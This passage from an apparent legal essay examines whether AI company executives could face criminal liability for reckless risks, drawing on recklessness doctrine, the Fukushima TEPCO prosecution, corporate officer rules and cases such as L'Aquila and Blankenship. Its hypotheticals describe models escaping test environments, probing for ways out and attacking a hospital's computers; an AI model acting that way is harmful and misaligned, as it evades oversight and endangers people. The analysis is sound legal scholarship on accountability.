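Some American law supports the first reading. The Ohio Revised Code defines a substantial risk as "a strong possibility, as contrasted with a remote or significant possibility". No developer would start a run that had a strong possibility of killing a million people. Under a literal reading, the executive therefore could not be reckless about a catastrophe, and even the driver would probably escape conviction.

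The Colorado judges took the other view, holding that a court must consider both the likelihood of the harm and its magnitude. They gave the example of someone who loads one chamber of a revolver, points it at another person's head and pulls the trigger. The chance of death is no more than one in six, but the risk is plainly substantial. They also quoted a Utah court's remark that when the possible harm is death, "only some likelihood" of it might be enough for most people to call the risk substantial and unjustifiable. Weighing both factors is also the better reading of the *Model Penal Code*, which requires courts to consider the "nature and degree" of the risk. But the judges were comparing death with minor injuries. They did not have to decide whether a small risk to a million people is worse than a larger risk to one, and a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that it is.

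Courts have good reason to be cautious about multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. A 1 in 100 million chance of killing a million people gives 0.01 expected deaths, the same as the driver's. Engineers cannot tell a risk that small from a risk of 1 in 10,000 by testing a model, and neither can a jury. If courts relied on multiplication alone, almost any imaginable route to catastrophe would count as a substantial risk, and guilt would depend on a number that nobody could measure.

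Alexander and Ferzan, who think that results should not affect punishment, would accept part of this. They would drop the requirement that the risk be substantial and only weigh the risk against the reasons for taking it. Simons notes that an unfriendly critic could call this absurd, because it would extend criminal liability to tiny risks, such as those created by a leisurely stroll through a crowd. A court could avoid that result by considering magnitude only when there is evidence of how the disaster would happen. Shue's condition that the mechanism be well understood, which McKinnon borrowed for postericide, would set this limit. The memo contains such evidence for an escape and an attack on computers, but much less for a million deaths.

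Small risks add up when they are repeated. A company that took a 1 in 10,000 risk a hundred times would have about a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, the same as the driver's. A charge based on a single decision would leave out this accumulated risk, so a prosecutor might do better to charge a course of conduct, if one person was responsible for all of it.

### Benefits, rivals and common practice

Taking a substantial risk is not reckless if there is a good enough reason for it. The Colorado Supreme Court used the example of a surgeon who is justified in performing an operation that has a 75% chance of killing the patient, because the patient will certainly die without it. AI executives could claim to be in a similar position, since a powerful model might help cure diseases that kill millions of people.

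The arithmetic can favour them. Suppose a new model would save 100,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research. A two-week delay would then lead to about 3,800 deaths, far more than the 100 expected from the training run. The best reply is that the benefits are uncertain too. Alexander and Ferzan's formula, as Simons quotes it, discounts the defendant's interests by the probability of advancing them. If there is only a 1% chance that this run will bring those benefits, the expected deaths from delay fall to 38, and the executive should wait. A second reply is that the surgeon's patient agreed to the operation and stands to gain from it, whereas most of the people an escaped model might harm never agreed to the risk. These replies are strong when two weeks' work would have fixed the test environment, but weaker when the developer has taken every known precaution and some risk remains.

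Executives also argue that if they stopped, a less careful rival would build the same thing. Suppose the rival's run would carry a risk of 2 in 10,000, and the defendant's carries 1 in 10,000. If the defendant's success leads the rival to give up, the world is safer. If the rival carries on regardless, the total risk rises to about 3 in 10,000. So the defendant needs evidence that going ahead would stop or slow the rival, and competition often has the opposite effect. Every developer can also make the same claim about the others, so accepting it would mean that nobody is ever reckless, however dangerous the race becomes. Anthropic's policy requires extra approval for a case that leans heavily on this reasoning. At best, the argument justifies taking part in frontier development, but not using a badly secured test environment.

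Expert disagreement strengthens the defence, because an executive who sincerely agrees with researchers who think the danger is imaginary may not be aware of any risk. The prosecutor could reply that when one of two competent mechanics tells you the brakes are about to fail, you know there is a risk, even if you prefer the other mechanic's opinion. The strength of this reply depends on who gave the warning and why. A warning from a colleague who has watched the model look for ways out of its test environment is harder to dismiss than one from an outside theorist.

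The Cambridge legal scholar Findlay Stark argues that defendants should normally count as reckless only if they reasonably believe that they are exposing others to a risk. An executive's unfounded fear of AI would not be enough. This would limit prosecutors' use of alarming risk estimates that executives give at conferences and on podcasts, because prosecutors would have to show that the speaker had reasonable grounds for them.

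Finally, a defendant can point out that every other company did the same. The Code's standard is the conduct of a law-abiding person, and a whole industry can fall short of it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a civil case about tugboats that sailed into a storm without working radios, Judge Learned Hand held that an entire trade may be too slow to adopt a necessary precaution, so its customs do not settle what is reasonable. Still, a criminal jury must find a gross deviation from the Code's standard, and normal practice is hard to describe that way. Hall's jurors knew how people really ski and convicted him anyway, though only of the lesser offence. Developers also behave differently. Prosecutors can cite OpenAI's two-week pause in one kind of training in 2026 as an example of what a company can do when a model's abilities worry it.

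Government approval would protect an executive better than common practice does. The *Model Penal Code* gives a defence to people who believe their conduct is legal and reasonably relied on an official grant of permission that later turns out to be invalid. Neither a rival's behaviour nor their own company's safety framework gives them that defence.

### The Fukushima tsunami estimate

Courts have seldom had to decide whether executives should have foreseen a rare catastrophe. The closest case is the prosecution of three leaders of Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) over the March 2011 disaster at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The charge was professional negligence causing death and injury, so prosecutors did not have to prove that the three had consciously disregarded the danger. Courts at every level acquitted them.

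The Supreme Court of Japan's *業務上過失致死傷被告事件* (2025) sets out what TEPCO knew about the tsunami risk to its Fukushima plant. The plant's main buildings stood on ground 10 metres above the local reference level. In July 2002 a government earthquake research body warned that an earthquake like the one behind the great tsunami of 1896 could happen anywhere along a long stretch of the Japan Trench, which runs past Fukushima, and put the probability at about 20% within 30 years. TEPCO commissioned an affiliate to work out what this would mean for the plant, and in spring 2008 the affiliate reported that the water could reach 15.707 metres.

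The result went to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division. In July 2008 Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the forecast before the company built any defences. In early August he explained the plan to Ichiro Takekuro, the head of the division. The plant kept running, and TEPCO did not report the estimate to the government until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami struck. The tsunami flooded the site and knocked out the cooling systems, and hydrogen explosions wrecked the reactor buildings. The indictment listed 13 people injured in the explosions and 44 who died after being evacuated from hospital or care.

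*Reflections on the TEPCO Trial* (Johnson, Fukurai and Hirayama, 2020) describes how 1,324 Fukushima residents filed a criminal complaint in 2012 against 33 executives and officials. Japan's professional prosecutors declined to charge anyone, but panels of eleven randomly chosen citizens overruled them by voting twice for indictment, as Japanese law allows. Court-appointed lawyers then charged Muto, Takekuro and the former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, in February 2016. A different panel approved the decision not to charge five less senior people from TEPCO and the nuclear regulator. The Tokyo First Prosecution Review Commission's *議決の要旨* (2016) stressed that their positions and powers were very different from those of the executives.

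The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in September 2019, and the Tokyo High Court upheld the acquittals in January 2023. The High Court found that the prosecution had not proved that a sea wall or any other defence would have been ready by March 2011, so the only way to prevent the disaster was to shut the plant down until the work was finished. Because a shutdown is a drastic step for a company with a legal duty to supply electricity, the court required a high degree of foreseeability, meaning that the information available had to show a "realistic possibility" of a tsunami higher than 10 metres.

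The judges decided that the estimate did not meet this standard because it depended on a weak forecast. In 2003 the research body had rated its own confidence in both the location and the probability of such earthquakes as "somewhat low". The engineers' society used a method that assumed no source of large tsunamis off Fukushima, and nuclear regulators and local governments had not fully adopted the forecast. On 5 March 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously found nothing unreasonable in the judges' decision and made the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro final. Katsumata had died the previous October. According to Newsday, the case was the only criminal trial over the accident.

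The low probability of such an earthquake may explain why the judges hesitated. If the forecast was right and the danger was constant, the chance of one anywhere along that stretch of the trench between April 2008 and the disaster was about 2%, and the chance of one close enough to flood the plant was lower still. But a nuclear accident can harm many people, and a court that weighed the magnitude of the harm, as the Colorado Supreme Court did, could easily call that risk substantial. The Japanese judges emphasized the quality of the evidence and the burden of the remedy.

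Johnson and colleagues think the courts got it wrong. TEPCO could have moved the emergency power supplies to higher ground or put them in watertight rooms, and they argue that the District Court made conviction harder by treating shutdown as the only option. They also complain that the court applied a lower standard of care to a nuclear plant than courts apply to car accidents. Their point about cheaper precautions is good, but the prosecution still had to prove at trial that TEPCO could have finished the work in time, and the courts found that it had not proved this. The criminal law scholar 前田 (2025), in *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, thinks the outcome follows naturally from earlier Japanese cases, in which judges weigh the duties to foresee and avoid harm according to the facts and consider the activity's social value.

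Another court reached the opposite conclusion about the same evidence. TEPCO shareholders had sued the company's former directors, and in July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay TEPCO 13.321 trillion yen, according to Courts of Japan's *損害賠償請求事件* (2022). The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) reported that the judges found "considerable scientific reliability" in the government's forecast and called Muto's decision to delay "unforgivable". The Tokyo High Court cancelled the award on 6 June 2025, according to CNIC's *News Watch*. The lower burden of proof in civil cases may partly explain the different outcomes, but the judges also disagreed about how seriously a responsible executive should have taken the forecast.

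An AI executive's lawyers would use the TEPCO case to argue that warnings about catastrophe are even more speculative than the tsunami forecast. Seismologists had the 1896 earthquake to work from, but no AI model has ever killed a million people. The executive with the memo would still be worse off than Muto in two respects. The memo is about tests on the model itself, whereas TEPCO's estimate depended on a disputed theory about a whole stretch of sea floor. Postponing a training run also does not cut off anyone's electricity, so a court following the Japanese reasoning could require less foreseeability before expecting the executive to stop.

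Supreme Court judge Koichi Kusano agreed with the acquittals but thought the prosecution might have chosen the wrong charge. In a separate opinion, he argued that TEPCO had a duty to report the 2008 estimate to the government promptly, and had failed to do so for more than two years and ten months. The government had the power to order safety work, and the reactors had to stop for inspection at least every 13 months. Kusano reasoned that if TEPCO had reported in time, the government might have ordered defences against a 15.7-metre tsunami. Reactors that had stopped for inspection could not then have restarted until the work was complete, so all of them might have been off when the wave arrived.

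On this theory, the executives only had to recognise that the estimate was important and pass it on to people with the authority to act, even if they were not sure enough of the danger to close a power station. Kusano admitted that the government might not have given the order without delay. A prosecutor who brought a similar case against an AI executive for withholding a test result would first have to find a law that required the executive to report it, and would then face the same uncertainty about whether the government would have acted promptly.

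## Attribution: picking out the responsible person inside a company

The executive with the memo is easy to identify because one person both read the warning and approved the run. In a large company, knowledge and decisions are usually spread among more people. Suppose one engineer shortens a round of tests to meet a deadline, another reuses a test environment built for weaker models, and a manager lends the team's security specialist to a different project. Each decision is defensible on its own, but together they allow a model to escape, and nobody knew enough to foresee it.

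In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the difficulty of picking out who is responsible within a government the problem of many hands. It is a serious obstacle for criminal law because recklessness is a state of one person's mind. A prosecutor cannot convict one engineer by adding in what another knew. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, notes that American courts have sometimes combined employees' knowledge to hold a company liable, but that does not give a prosecutor an individual to charge.

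Something similar may already have happened in AI. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and disclosed three intrusions that it had missed. Slabe recounts that they came from test environments that were not sealed "due to a misunderstanding". If two people each thought the other had sealed an environment, neither consciously took a risk.

In other cases, several people know about a danger and each leaves it to someone else to act. The law handles these cases better because it has several ways to decide which of them is guilty.

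### Committing the offence or helping with it

Employees who commit an offence themselves, with the required state of mind, are guilty even if they acted for their employer. James Carlson sold mislabelled synthetic drugs from his shop in Duluth, Minnesota, and a federal appeals court upheld his convictions in 2016. Because he took part in the sales himself, prosecutors did not need a special rule to link him to them. In an AI company, the executive who approves a run and the engineer who starts it have both acted personally, but the engineer may not know about the warning.

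A person can also be guilty as an accomplice. In English law, they must intend to assist or encourage the crime and know the facts that make it criminal. Doing nothing is sometimes enough if the person had the right to control what others were doing. The Law Commission's *Corporate Criminal Liability Options Paper* (2022) gives the example of *R v Gaunt*, in which the general manager of a waste company pleaded guilty to the racially aggravated harassment of an employee. He knew about the harassment and accepted that his inaction might have encouraged it, though he had neither joined in nor witnessed it.

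The Commission, which advises the government on law reform, points out two gaps. The first is that a boss's silence can hardly encourage employees who do not realise that the boss knows what they are doing. The second is that a court can convict the main offender of a strict liability offence without proof of fault, but a careless director who let the offence happen escapes liability because accomplices must have intention and knowledge.

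### Consent, connivance and neglect

British statutes often fill these gaps with a standard clause. If a company commits an offence with the "consent or connivance" of a director, manager, company secretary or similar officer, that person is guilty of the offence too. The Commission found the phrase in 1,456 pieces of legislation. The company can only be fined, but the officer can go to prison if the offence allows it.

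An officer who connives turns a blind eye to what the company is doing. An officer who consents must know about the conduct, but need not know that it is illegal. The Court of Appeal has held that directors who do not realise that an activity needs a licence can still "know" that their company does not have one. If Parliament made it a crime to train a powerful model without a licence, executives could not escape liability by claiming not to know about the requirement.

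These clauses apply only to people who help govern the company. In *R v Boal*, the court decided that the deputy manager of a bookshop was not a manager in this sense, because he might have been responsible only for running the shop day to day. Most researchers and team leaders at an AI company would fall outside the clauses for the same reason.

Some statutes also impose liability for neglect, which does not require knowledge. A judge once interpreted neglect to mean deliberately avoiding the truth, and directed the acquittal of Railtrack directors charged with safety offences over the Hatfield rail crash, which killed four passengers. The Court of Appeal rejected that interpretation in *R v P* (2007). Neglect requires only that something should have prompted the director to ask questions and the director took no action, although directors may properly leave many matters to colleagues.

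Neglect clauses can have strange results. Under a 2015 statute on specialist printing equipment, a court can convict a director of supplying equipment knowing that it would be used for crime, even if the director was only careless and did not know. The Commission sensibly concluded that neglect should be enough only for offences of strict liability or negligence.

Under all these clauses, prosecutors must first prove that the company committed the offence. That has been easier with small companies, because English law used to treat only the guilty mind of a few people at the very top as the company's own. Slabe notes that the law now extends this to senior managers acting within their authority.

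### The responsible corporate officer doctrine

Under American food and drug law, an executive can be convicted of a violation without having known about it. Joseph Dotterweich was president of the Buffalo Pharmacal Company, which repackaged other firms' drugs and shipped them under its own label. Two shipments were mislabelled and one was adulterated. The jury convicted Dotterweich but could not agree on a verdict for the company.

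In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Dotterweich's conviction by five votes to four. The majority ruled that the offence extended to everyone with "a responsible share" in the illegal transaction, but declined to specify which employees that included because a definition would be "too treacherous". Justice Murphy objected that guilt is personal, and that nobody had shown Dotterweich even knew about the shipments.

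The U.S. Supreme Court clarified the test in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park ran Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about unsanitary conditions, including signs of rodents, at the Philadelphia warehouse. Inspectors found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse the following year, and contaminated food was still there in March 1972. Park testified that he had delegated sanitation to "dependable subordinates". The trial court fined him $50 on each of five counts.

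The Supreme Court upheld his conviction. Under its test, officers are guilty if their position gave them the responsibility and authority to prevent a violation, or correct it promptly, and they failed to do so. But the law does not demand what is "objectively impossible", so officers can argue that they were powerless. They must produce some evidence of this, and the prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that they had the power to act. Park would have struggled with that defence. The court remarked that even if nobody could fully control 874 shops day to day, a chief executive might still keep 16 warehouses clean. The Philadelphia letter had also warned him that he could not rely on his system of delegation.

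Two egg producers later went to prison under the doctrine. The Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Austin DeCoster* (2016) concerned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens. Jack DeCoster owned it and his son Peter was chief operating officer. From 2006, tests of the barns and hens found salmonella increasingly often. Yet apart from one test in April 2009, the company did not test its eggs or divert them from the market until July 2010. Federal officials estimated that contaminated eggs made about 56,000 Americans ill that year.

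Both men pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, and the government accepted that they had not known the eggs were contaminated. The trial judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. They appealed, arguing that the constitution did not allow prison for people who had not known of the contamination, but they did not claim to have been powerless to prevent it. They lost two to one. The main opinion found them liable for "negligently failing to prevent" the outbreak. Judge Gruender, whose vote decided the case, wrote separately that the *Park* test always requires negligence, while Judge Beam dissented because he saw no proof of a guilty mind. An officer facing prison for what subordinates did can therefore argue that the prosecution must prove negligence, at least in the states this court covers.

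Like the positive tests in the barns, a worrying early evaluation shows that something may be wrong and that the company should look more closely before going ahead. A chief executive who saw such a result and simply never ordered more tests would not be wilfully blind, but could be guilty under the *Park* test. Even if nobody knew how to make the model safe, the chief executive could not easily plead powerlessness, because the company could leave it switched off. That defence would be more useful to a safety chief whom the company had overruled. But the *Park* doctrine requires an underlying criminal offence, and the frontier AI statutes of California and New York carry only civil penalties.

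### Workplace manslaughter in Australia

Victoria is one of several Australian states with a workplace manslaughter offence. An officer there commits the offence if their negligent conduct breaches a safety duty that the company owes and causes someone's death. The conduct must fall far short of what a reasonable person would have done and involve a high risk of death, serious injury or serious illness. Ordinary employees cannot commit the offence.

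In 2021 Laith Hanna, the director of a Melbourne stone company, was driving a forklift with a raised load when it tipped over and killed a contractor. The company pleaded guilty to workplace manslaughter, and in 2024 the Supreme Court of Victoria initially fined it A$1.3 million. Hanna admitted that he had failed to take reasonable care as an officer and received a two-year community correction order. Prosecutors could easily connect him with the death because he was driving. It would be much harder to prove that a death resulted from the negligence of an officer several levels above the engineer who started a training run.

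### Britain's senior managers regime

After the 2007–08 financial crisis, many people in Britain concluded that senior bankers had escaped personal responsibility for the failure of their banks, as City AM's *Jail bankers for failure?* (2016) recalls. The regime that took effect in March 2016 tries to establish who is responsible before anything goes wrong. It works in four steps:

1. The two financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), designate certain senior jobs. A bank needs their approval before it appoints anyone to one of these jobs.
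2. The bank submits a statement of each senior manager's responsibilities and reports any changes. It must assign certain responsibilities, such as making sure that its policies guard against financial crime.
3. Senior managers must take reasonable steps to prevent the bank from breaking the rules in their own area. If they do not, the regulators can fine them or ban them from the industry.
4. A senior manager whose decision causes the bank to fail may be guilty of a crime.

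The original plan required managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps. The government dropped that requirement, so regulators must now prove that a manager did not take them. A lawyer welcomed the change in the Financial Reporter's *'Reckless' senior bankers face jail under new law*.

The case of Carlos Abarca shows what the duty can mean for a technology executive. In April 2018 his bank, TSB, moved its customers to a new computer system, and failures locked many of them out of their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised its main supplier properly. The PRA did not have to show that he wrote any faulty software or wanted the move to fail. Such cases have been rare. Sheen reports in *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years* that the FCA opened 34 investigations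 in that time.

The duty may be harder to apply to systems that act on their own. According to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026), the Mills Review of AI in retail finance found that a manager will struggle to demonstrate reasonable steps where people monitor an AI system but cannot easily show that they have meaningful control over it. An AI developer would have the same difficulty with a model's individual actions, though less with the decision to deploy it.

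Section 36 of the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013* creates the crime in the fourth step. The prosecution must prove that a senior manager took or agreed to a decision about how the bank would do business, or failed to take available steps to prevent it. The manager must have been aware of a risk that the decision might cause the bank to fail, and must have behaved far worse than anyone could reasonably expect of a person in that position. The decision must also have caused the failure. The mental element resembles recklessness, but the prosecution does not have to prove that the risk was substantial. The maximum sentence is seven years.

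There is no public record of a prosecution under section 36 in the ten years since it took effect. The barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court predicted in *Prosecuting bankers under the banking reform act 2013* that there would not be many prosecutions, partly because the offence covers only senior managers.

Few British banks have failed since 2016. The best-known failure, that of Silicon Valley Bank's British arm in March 2023, followed the collapse of its American parent. Causation is also hard to prove, because banks often fail after years of lending decisions and changes in the market. A document may show who was in charge, but a prosecutor must still prove that one decision brought down the bank, so the problem of many hands returns. An AI offence that applied only after a catastrophe could have the same weakness.

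### Who would be guilty after a bad decision

Suppose a new model fails an evaluation by getting past the network restrictions in its test environment. A researcher reports this, and the safety lead recommends a delay until the security team fixes the problem. A vice-president reads the report and the recommendation and approves internal deployment anyway. An engineer switches the model on. Nobody tells the board, whose members include the chief executive. The model attacks a hospital's computers and a patient dies.

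Suppose also that a statute makes it an offence for a company to deploy a model in these circumstances, and that the jurisdiction has adopted all the rules described above.

| Route | Most likely to be liable | Possibly liable |
|---|---|---|
| Committing reckless manslaughter | Vice-president | Engineer, if aware that the model might kill someone |
| Complicity in the company's offence | Vice-president | Engineer, if aware of the failed evaluation |
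| Consent or connivance | Vice-president | Safety lead, if senior enough and later willing to go along with the decision |
| Neglect | Vice-president | Chief executive and other directors, if something should have prompted them to ask |
| Responsible corporate officer | Vice-president | Chief executive; safety lead, if able to stop the deployment |
| Workplace manslaughter, as in Victoria | Vice-president, if an officer of the company | Chief executive, if grossly negligent about safety |
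| Senior managers regime | Vice-president, if a designated senior manager | Safety lead or chief executive, if responsible for this area |

The researcher is not liable under any route, because they reported the problem and approved nothing. The directors' ignorance protects them against a charge of consent or connivance, but not necessarily against one of neglect. A court would consider whether they had asked to see failed evaluations, and whether earlier incidents should have made them ask. The chief executive is the most exposed under the *Park* test, which depends on authority to prevent the violation, not on having read the report.

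The safety lead is more exposed to liability than they may seem. A lead who could only give advice has a good argument that they were powerless to prevent the violation, but one with a veto, such as the one OpenAI's guidelines give its head of safety over training runs, had the authority to prevent it and did not use it. An offence modelled on section 36 could also apply, because it covers managers who fail to take steps open to them, and the safety lead could have told the board. A written recommendation to delay would probably keep their conduct from falling "far below" the expected standard, but a careful person in that job would still take the matter to the board.

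### Whether junior staff would take the blame

Prosecutors may find it easier to convict an engineer than an executive. The engineer's name is in the system logs, while the executive may have approved the deployment with a few words in a meeting. After the self-driving car crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged only the backup driver. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for a system they had little control over.

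This is a good objection to relying only on ordinary offences such as reckless endangerment, which apply to people of any rank, but it is much weaker against rules that apply only to people with authority. Neither a consent or connivance clause nor the Victorian manslaughter offence would cover the engineer. A senior managers regime would also make it harder for the vice-president to claim that someone else was responsible for deployment.

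But named duties can also create scapegoats higher up. A company could make the safety lead responsible for every deployment while leaving the real decision to the vice-president. The defence of powerlessness would help a safety lead who could prove they lacked the power to decide, but only after a prosecution had begun. It would be better to place the duty on whoever can stop the deployment, and to have a regulator check that person's actual powers before approving the appointment. The law could also spread responsibility too widely. The Crown Prosecution Service told the Law Commission that large companies have many directors, and that they should not all answer for the company's failure to prevent an offence.

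Petrin expects the personal fault of managers to matter less in the long term, as the law focuses more on the company itself. That seems right for accidents that result from many small mistakes and that no individual could have foreseen. It is less convincing when someone has read a failed evaluation and approved deployment anyway. OpenAI's guidelines already name a senior leader to answer for each frontier training run, but a company can rewrite its own guidelines at any time. A British bank, by contrast, has had to notify the regulators when it changes a senior manager's responsibilities.

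## How scientists, engineers and executives have fared in court

The vice-president who approved deployment after a failed evaluation could be guilty under several rules, but the rules alone do not show how a prosecution would go. There has been no trial of an AI executive to learn from, so the best evidence comes from cases against scientists, engineers and executives in other fields.

The best-known cases suggest that convictions stand when the defendant broke a specific rule, hid something or made a false statement, but seldom when the complaint is only that the defendant misjudged an unfamiliar risk. If that is right, prosecutors would struggle with many of the AI decisions that worry people most, because those decisions are judgements about unfamiliar risks.

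| Defendant | What happened | Main charge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six scientists and an official, Italy | Earthquake in L'Aquila killed 309 people, 2009 | Manslaughter | Scientists acquitted on appeal; official's conviction upheld |
| Patrick Harran, chemistry professor | Laboratory fire killed an assistant, 2008–09 | Wilfully breaking workplace safety standards | Charges dismissed after a deal |
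| He Jiankui, gene-editing researcher | Three gene-edited babies born in China | Illegal medical practice | Three years in prison |
| Don Blankenship, mining executive | Mine explosion killed 29 people, 2010 | Conspiring to break mine safety rules | One year in prison, upheld |
| Stewart Parnell, food executive | Salmonella in peanut products killed nine people | Fraud and selling misbranded food | 28 years in prison, upheld |
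| Mark Forkner, Boeing pilot | Two 737 Max crashes killed 346 people | Fraud | Acquitted |
| Six Chernobyl staff, Soviet Union | Reactor exploded, 1986 | Breaking safety rules | Two to ten years in labour camps |
| Stockton Rush, submersible builder | The *Titan* imploded and killed five people, 2023 | None, because he died aboard | Investigators would have recommended manslaughter charges |
| Rafaela Vasquez, safety driver | Self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, 2018 | Negligent homicide | Pleaded guilty to endangerment; probation |

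### The L'Aquila earthquake

The Italian case came closest to punishing scientists for poor judgement alone. After months of small tremors in L'Aquila, a town east of Rome, an official panel, the Major Risks Commission, met on 31 March 2009 to assess the danger. Six days later a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people, according to Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal*. In October 2012 a local court convicted six scientists and one official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, of manslaughter. Each was sentenced to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutor had requested, according to Physics World.

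Prosecutors accused the defendants of negligently downplaying the risk (Mackinnon, 2014), so they did not have to prove that anyone knew an earthquake was coming. The trial judge, Marco Billi, insisted that he was not punishing a failed prediction. He criticised a "complete failure to properly analyse" the threat, and also blamed the scientists for ignoring a 1995 paper that said a major earthquake was certain to hit L'Aquila by 2015 (Science Chronicle, 2016). That forecast looks accurate now, but the scientists had to decide how much weight to give the paper before the earthquake happened.

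Evidence about what the defendants knew distinguished the scientists from the official. At the meeting, the scientists had clearly said a major earthquake was possible, though they didn't claim it was certain. De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, gave the public a much more reassuring message. According to Rosen (2014), a wiretap suggested that his boss, Guido Bertolaso, had called the meeting as a "media move" to calm the public. Billi thought the scientists had gone along with this uncritically, and that doing so made their guilt worse.

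Three appeal judges acquitted all six scientists in November 2014. In their 389-page explanation, they criticised the original convictions on several grounds and called Billi's reasoning "uncertain and fallacious" (Cartlidge, 2015, *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated*). Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittals a year later.

*Italy's supreme court clears L'Aquila earthquake scientists for good* (Cartlidge, 2015) reports that the court also upheld the conviction of De Bernardinis, whose sentence the appeal judges had cut to two years, suspended. Prosecutors had argued that his reassurances persuaded residents to sleep indoors on the night of the earthquake. The appeal court held him responsible for 13 deaths but not for 16 others, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. The split suggests that the judges wanted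 evidence of how each victim had reacted to his reassurances.

The same distinction could matter inside an AI company. A researcher who tells an internal meeting that a model might escape, but cannot say how likely this is, resembles the Italian scientists, while an executive who hears this and tells the public that the model is safe resembles De Bernardinis. The executive is in one way more to blame than De Bernardinis, because the executive's company built the model, whereas nobody on the Italian panel caused the earthquake.

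### Broken safety rules

Don Blankenship ran Massey Energy, which owned the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia. His prosecutors did not need to show that he had misjudged a risk, because federal inspectors had already told the company what it was doing wrong. The inspectors found 549 violations at the mine in 2009 alone. Many concerned poor ventilation and build-ups of combustible material, which were key factors in the deaths of 29 miners there on 5 April 2010.

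In *United States of America v. Donald L. Blankenship*, Judge Wynn (2017) set out the evidence of what Blankenship knew, viewing it in the light most favourable to the prosecution because the jury had convicted him. Blankenship received daily reports of the mine's safety violations, and a senior safety official at Massey warned him about the serious risks they posed. He nevertheless told the mine's manager that it was "cheaper to break the safety laws and pay the fines", and wrote in another message, "We'll worry about ventilation or other issues at an appropriate time." Less than two months before the explosion, the company cut the mine's staff, although employees had told Blankenship that short staffing was a key reason for the violations.

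Federal law makes it a crime for a mine operator to "willfully" break a mandatory safety standard. The judge at Blankenship's trial told jurors that this included acting with reckless disregard for whether a standard would be violated. Prosecutors therefore did not have to prove that he was aware of a substantial risk that miners would die, and they avoided most of the argument about probability that an ordinary reckless manslaughter charge would involve.

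The jury convicted Blankenship of conspiring to break the safety laws. It acquitted him of the other charges, including making false statements to the financial regulator about Massey's safety record. He received a year in prison and a $250,000 fine, the maximum for the offence.

On appeal, Blankenship's lawyers argued that recklessness was not enough for a wilful crime. Mining associations supported him and warned that treating recklessness as wilful would criminalise business decisions about dividing money between production and safety. The court rejected both arguments. It compared Blankenship to a driver who knows his brakes do not work and is liable even if he hopes to hurt nobody. The court's version of reckless disregard was also broader than the *Model Penal Code*'s definition of recklessness, since it extended to operators who closed their eyes to a standard they should have known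 about.

According to Justia's *United States v. Blankenship* (2021), Blankenship later obtained documents that under its own policies the government should have given him before trial, but his attempt to overturn the conviction failed.

An AI executive who approved one training run after another despite repeated warnings would look a lot like Blankenship. But inspectors could issue 549 citations only because there were detailed rules about ventilation, roof supports and coal dust, and because they went to the mine to check. An internal memo can prove that an AI executive knew of a danger, but a case like Blankenship's would also need a rule that the executive broke.

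Even a detailed rule may not lead to a conviction. Sheharbano Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles, was burned in a laboratory fire on 29 December 2008 and died 18 days later. Prosecutors charged her supervisor, Patrick Harran, with four felony counts of wilfully violating workplace safety standards. This was thought to be the first American criminal case to arise from an accident in an academic laboratory (Los Angeles Times, 2018).

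The alleged breaches were quite ordinary. According to the Daily Bruin (2012), the complaint accused Harran and the university of failing to provide proper chemical safety training, correct unsafe conditions promptly and require suitable clothing. State inspectors had already found that Sangji lacked proper training and should have been wearing protective clothing. The remaining question for a trial was whether Harran had broken the standards wilfully.

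The case never went to a jury. Prosecutors dropped the charges against the university's regents in 2012, after the regents accepted responsibility for the laboratory's conditions, agreed to safety measures and endowed a $500,000 scholarship in Sangji's name. In 2014 Harran made a deal to avoid prosecution if he met certain conditions for five years, including 800 hours of community service and, according to NBC Los Angeles' *UCLA Professor Charged in Fatal Lab Fire Settles to Avoid Prosecution*, a $10,000 fine. He acknowledged that he was "ultimately responsible" for the safety of people in his laboratory. Sangji's family had wanted a trial or a guilty plea. Chemistry World's *Criminal charges dismissed early against UCLA's Patrick Harran* reports that a judge dismissed the charges in September 2018, nine months early and against the prosecutors' wishes.

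Chinese prosecutors had an easier task with He Jiankui, who announced in November 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls to make them immune to HIV. A third edited baby followed. Scientists around the world feared the unknown effects of such edits, which the children could pass on to their descendants. But prosecutors charged He with practising medicine illegally, which did not depend on what the edits would do. Neither he nor his two co-defendants was a licensed doctor.

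The Shenzhen court also found that He had forged ethics review documents and deliberately violated national regulations on research and medicine, China Daily reported. He pleaded guilty, and the court sentenced him in December 2019 to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, then about $430,000, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019).

The case shows that a licensing offence can be used against a scientist whose experiment carries risks that nobody can measure. It is weaker evidence of how such a charge would fare against a determined defence, because the scientist pleaded guilty and, as KFF Health News' *Scientist Who Caused Global Upheaval Over Genetically Edited Babies Sentenced In China* notes, the trial was closed to the public.

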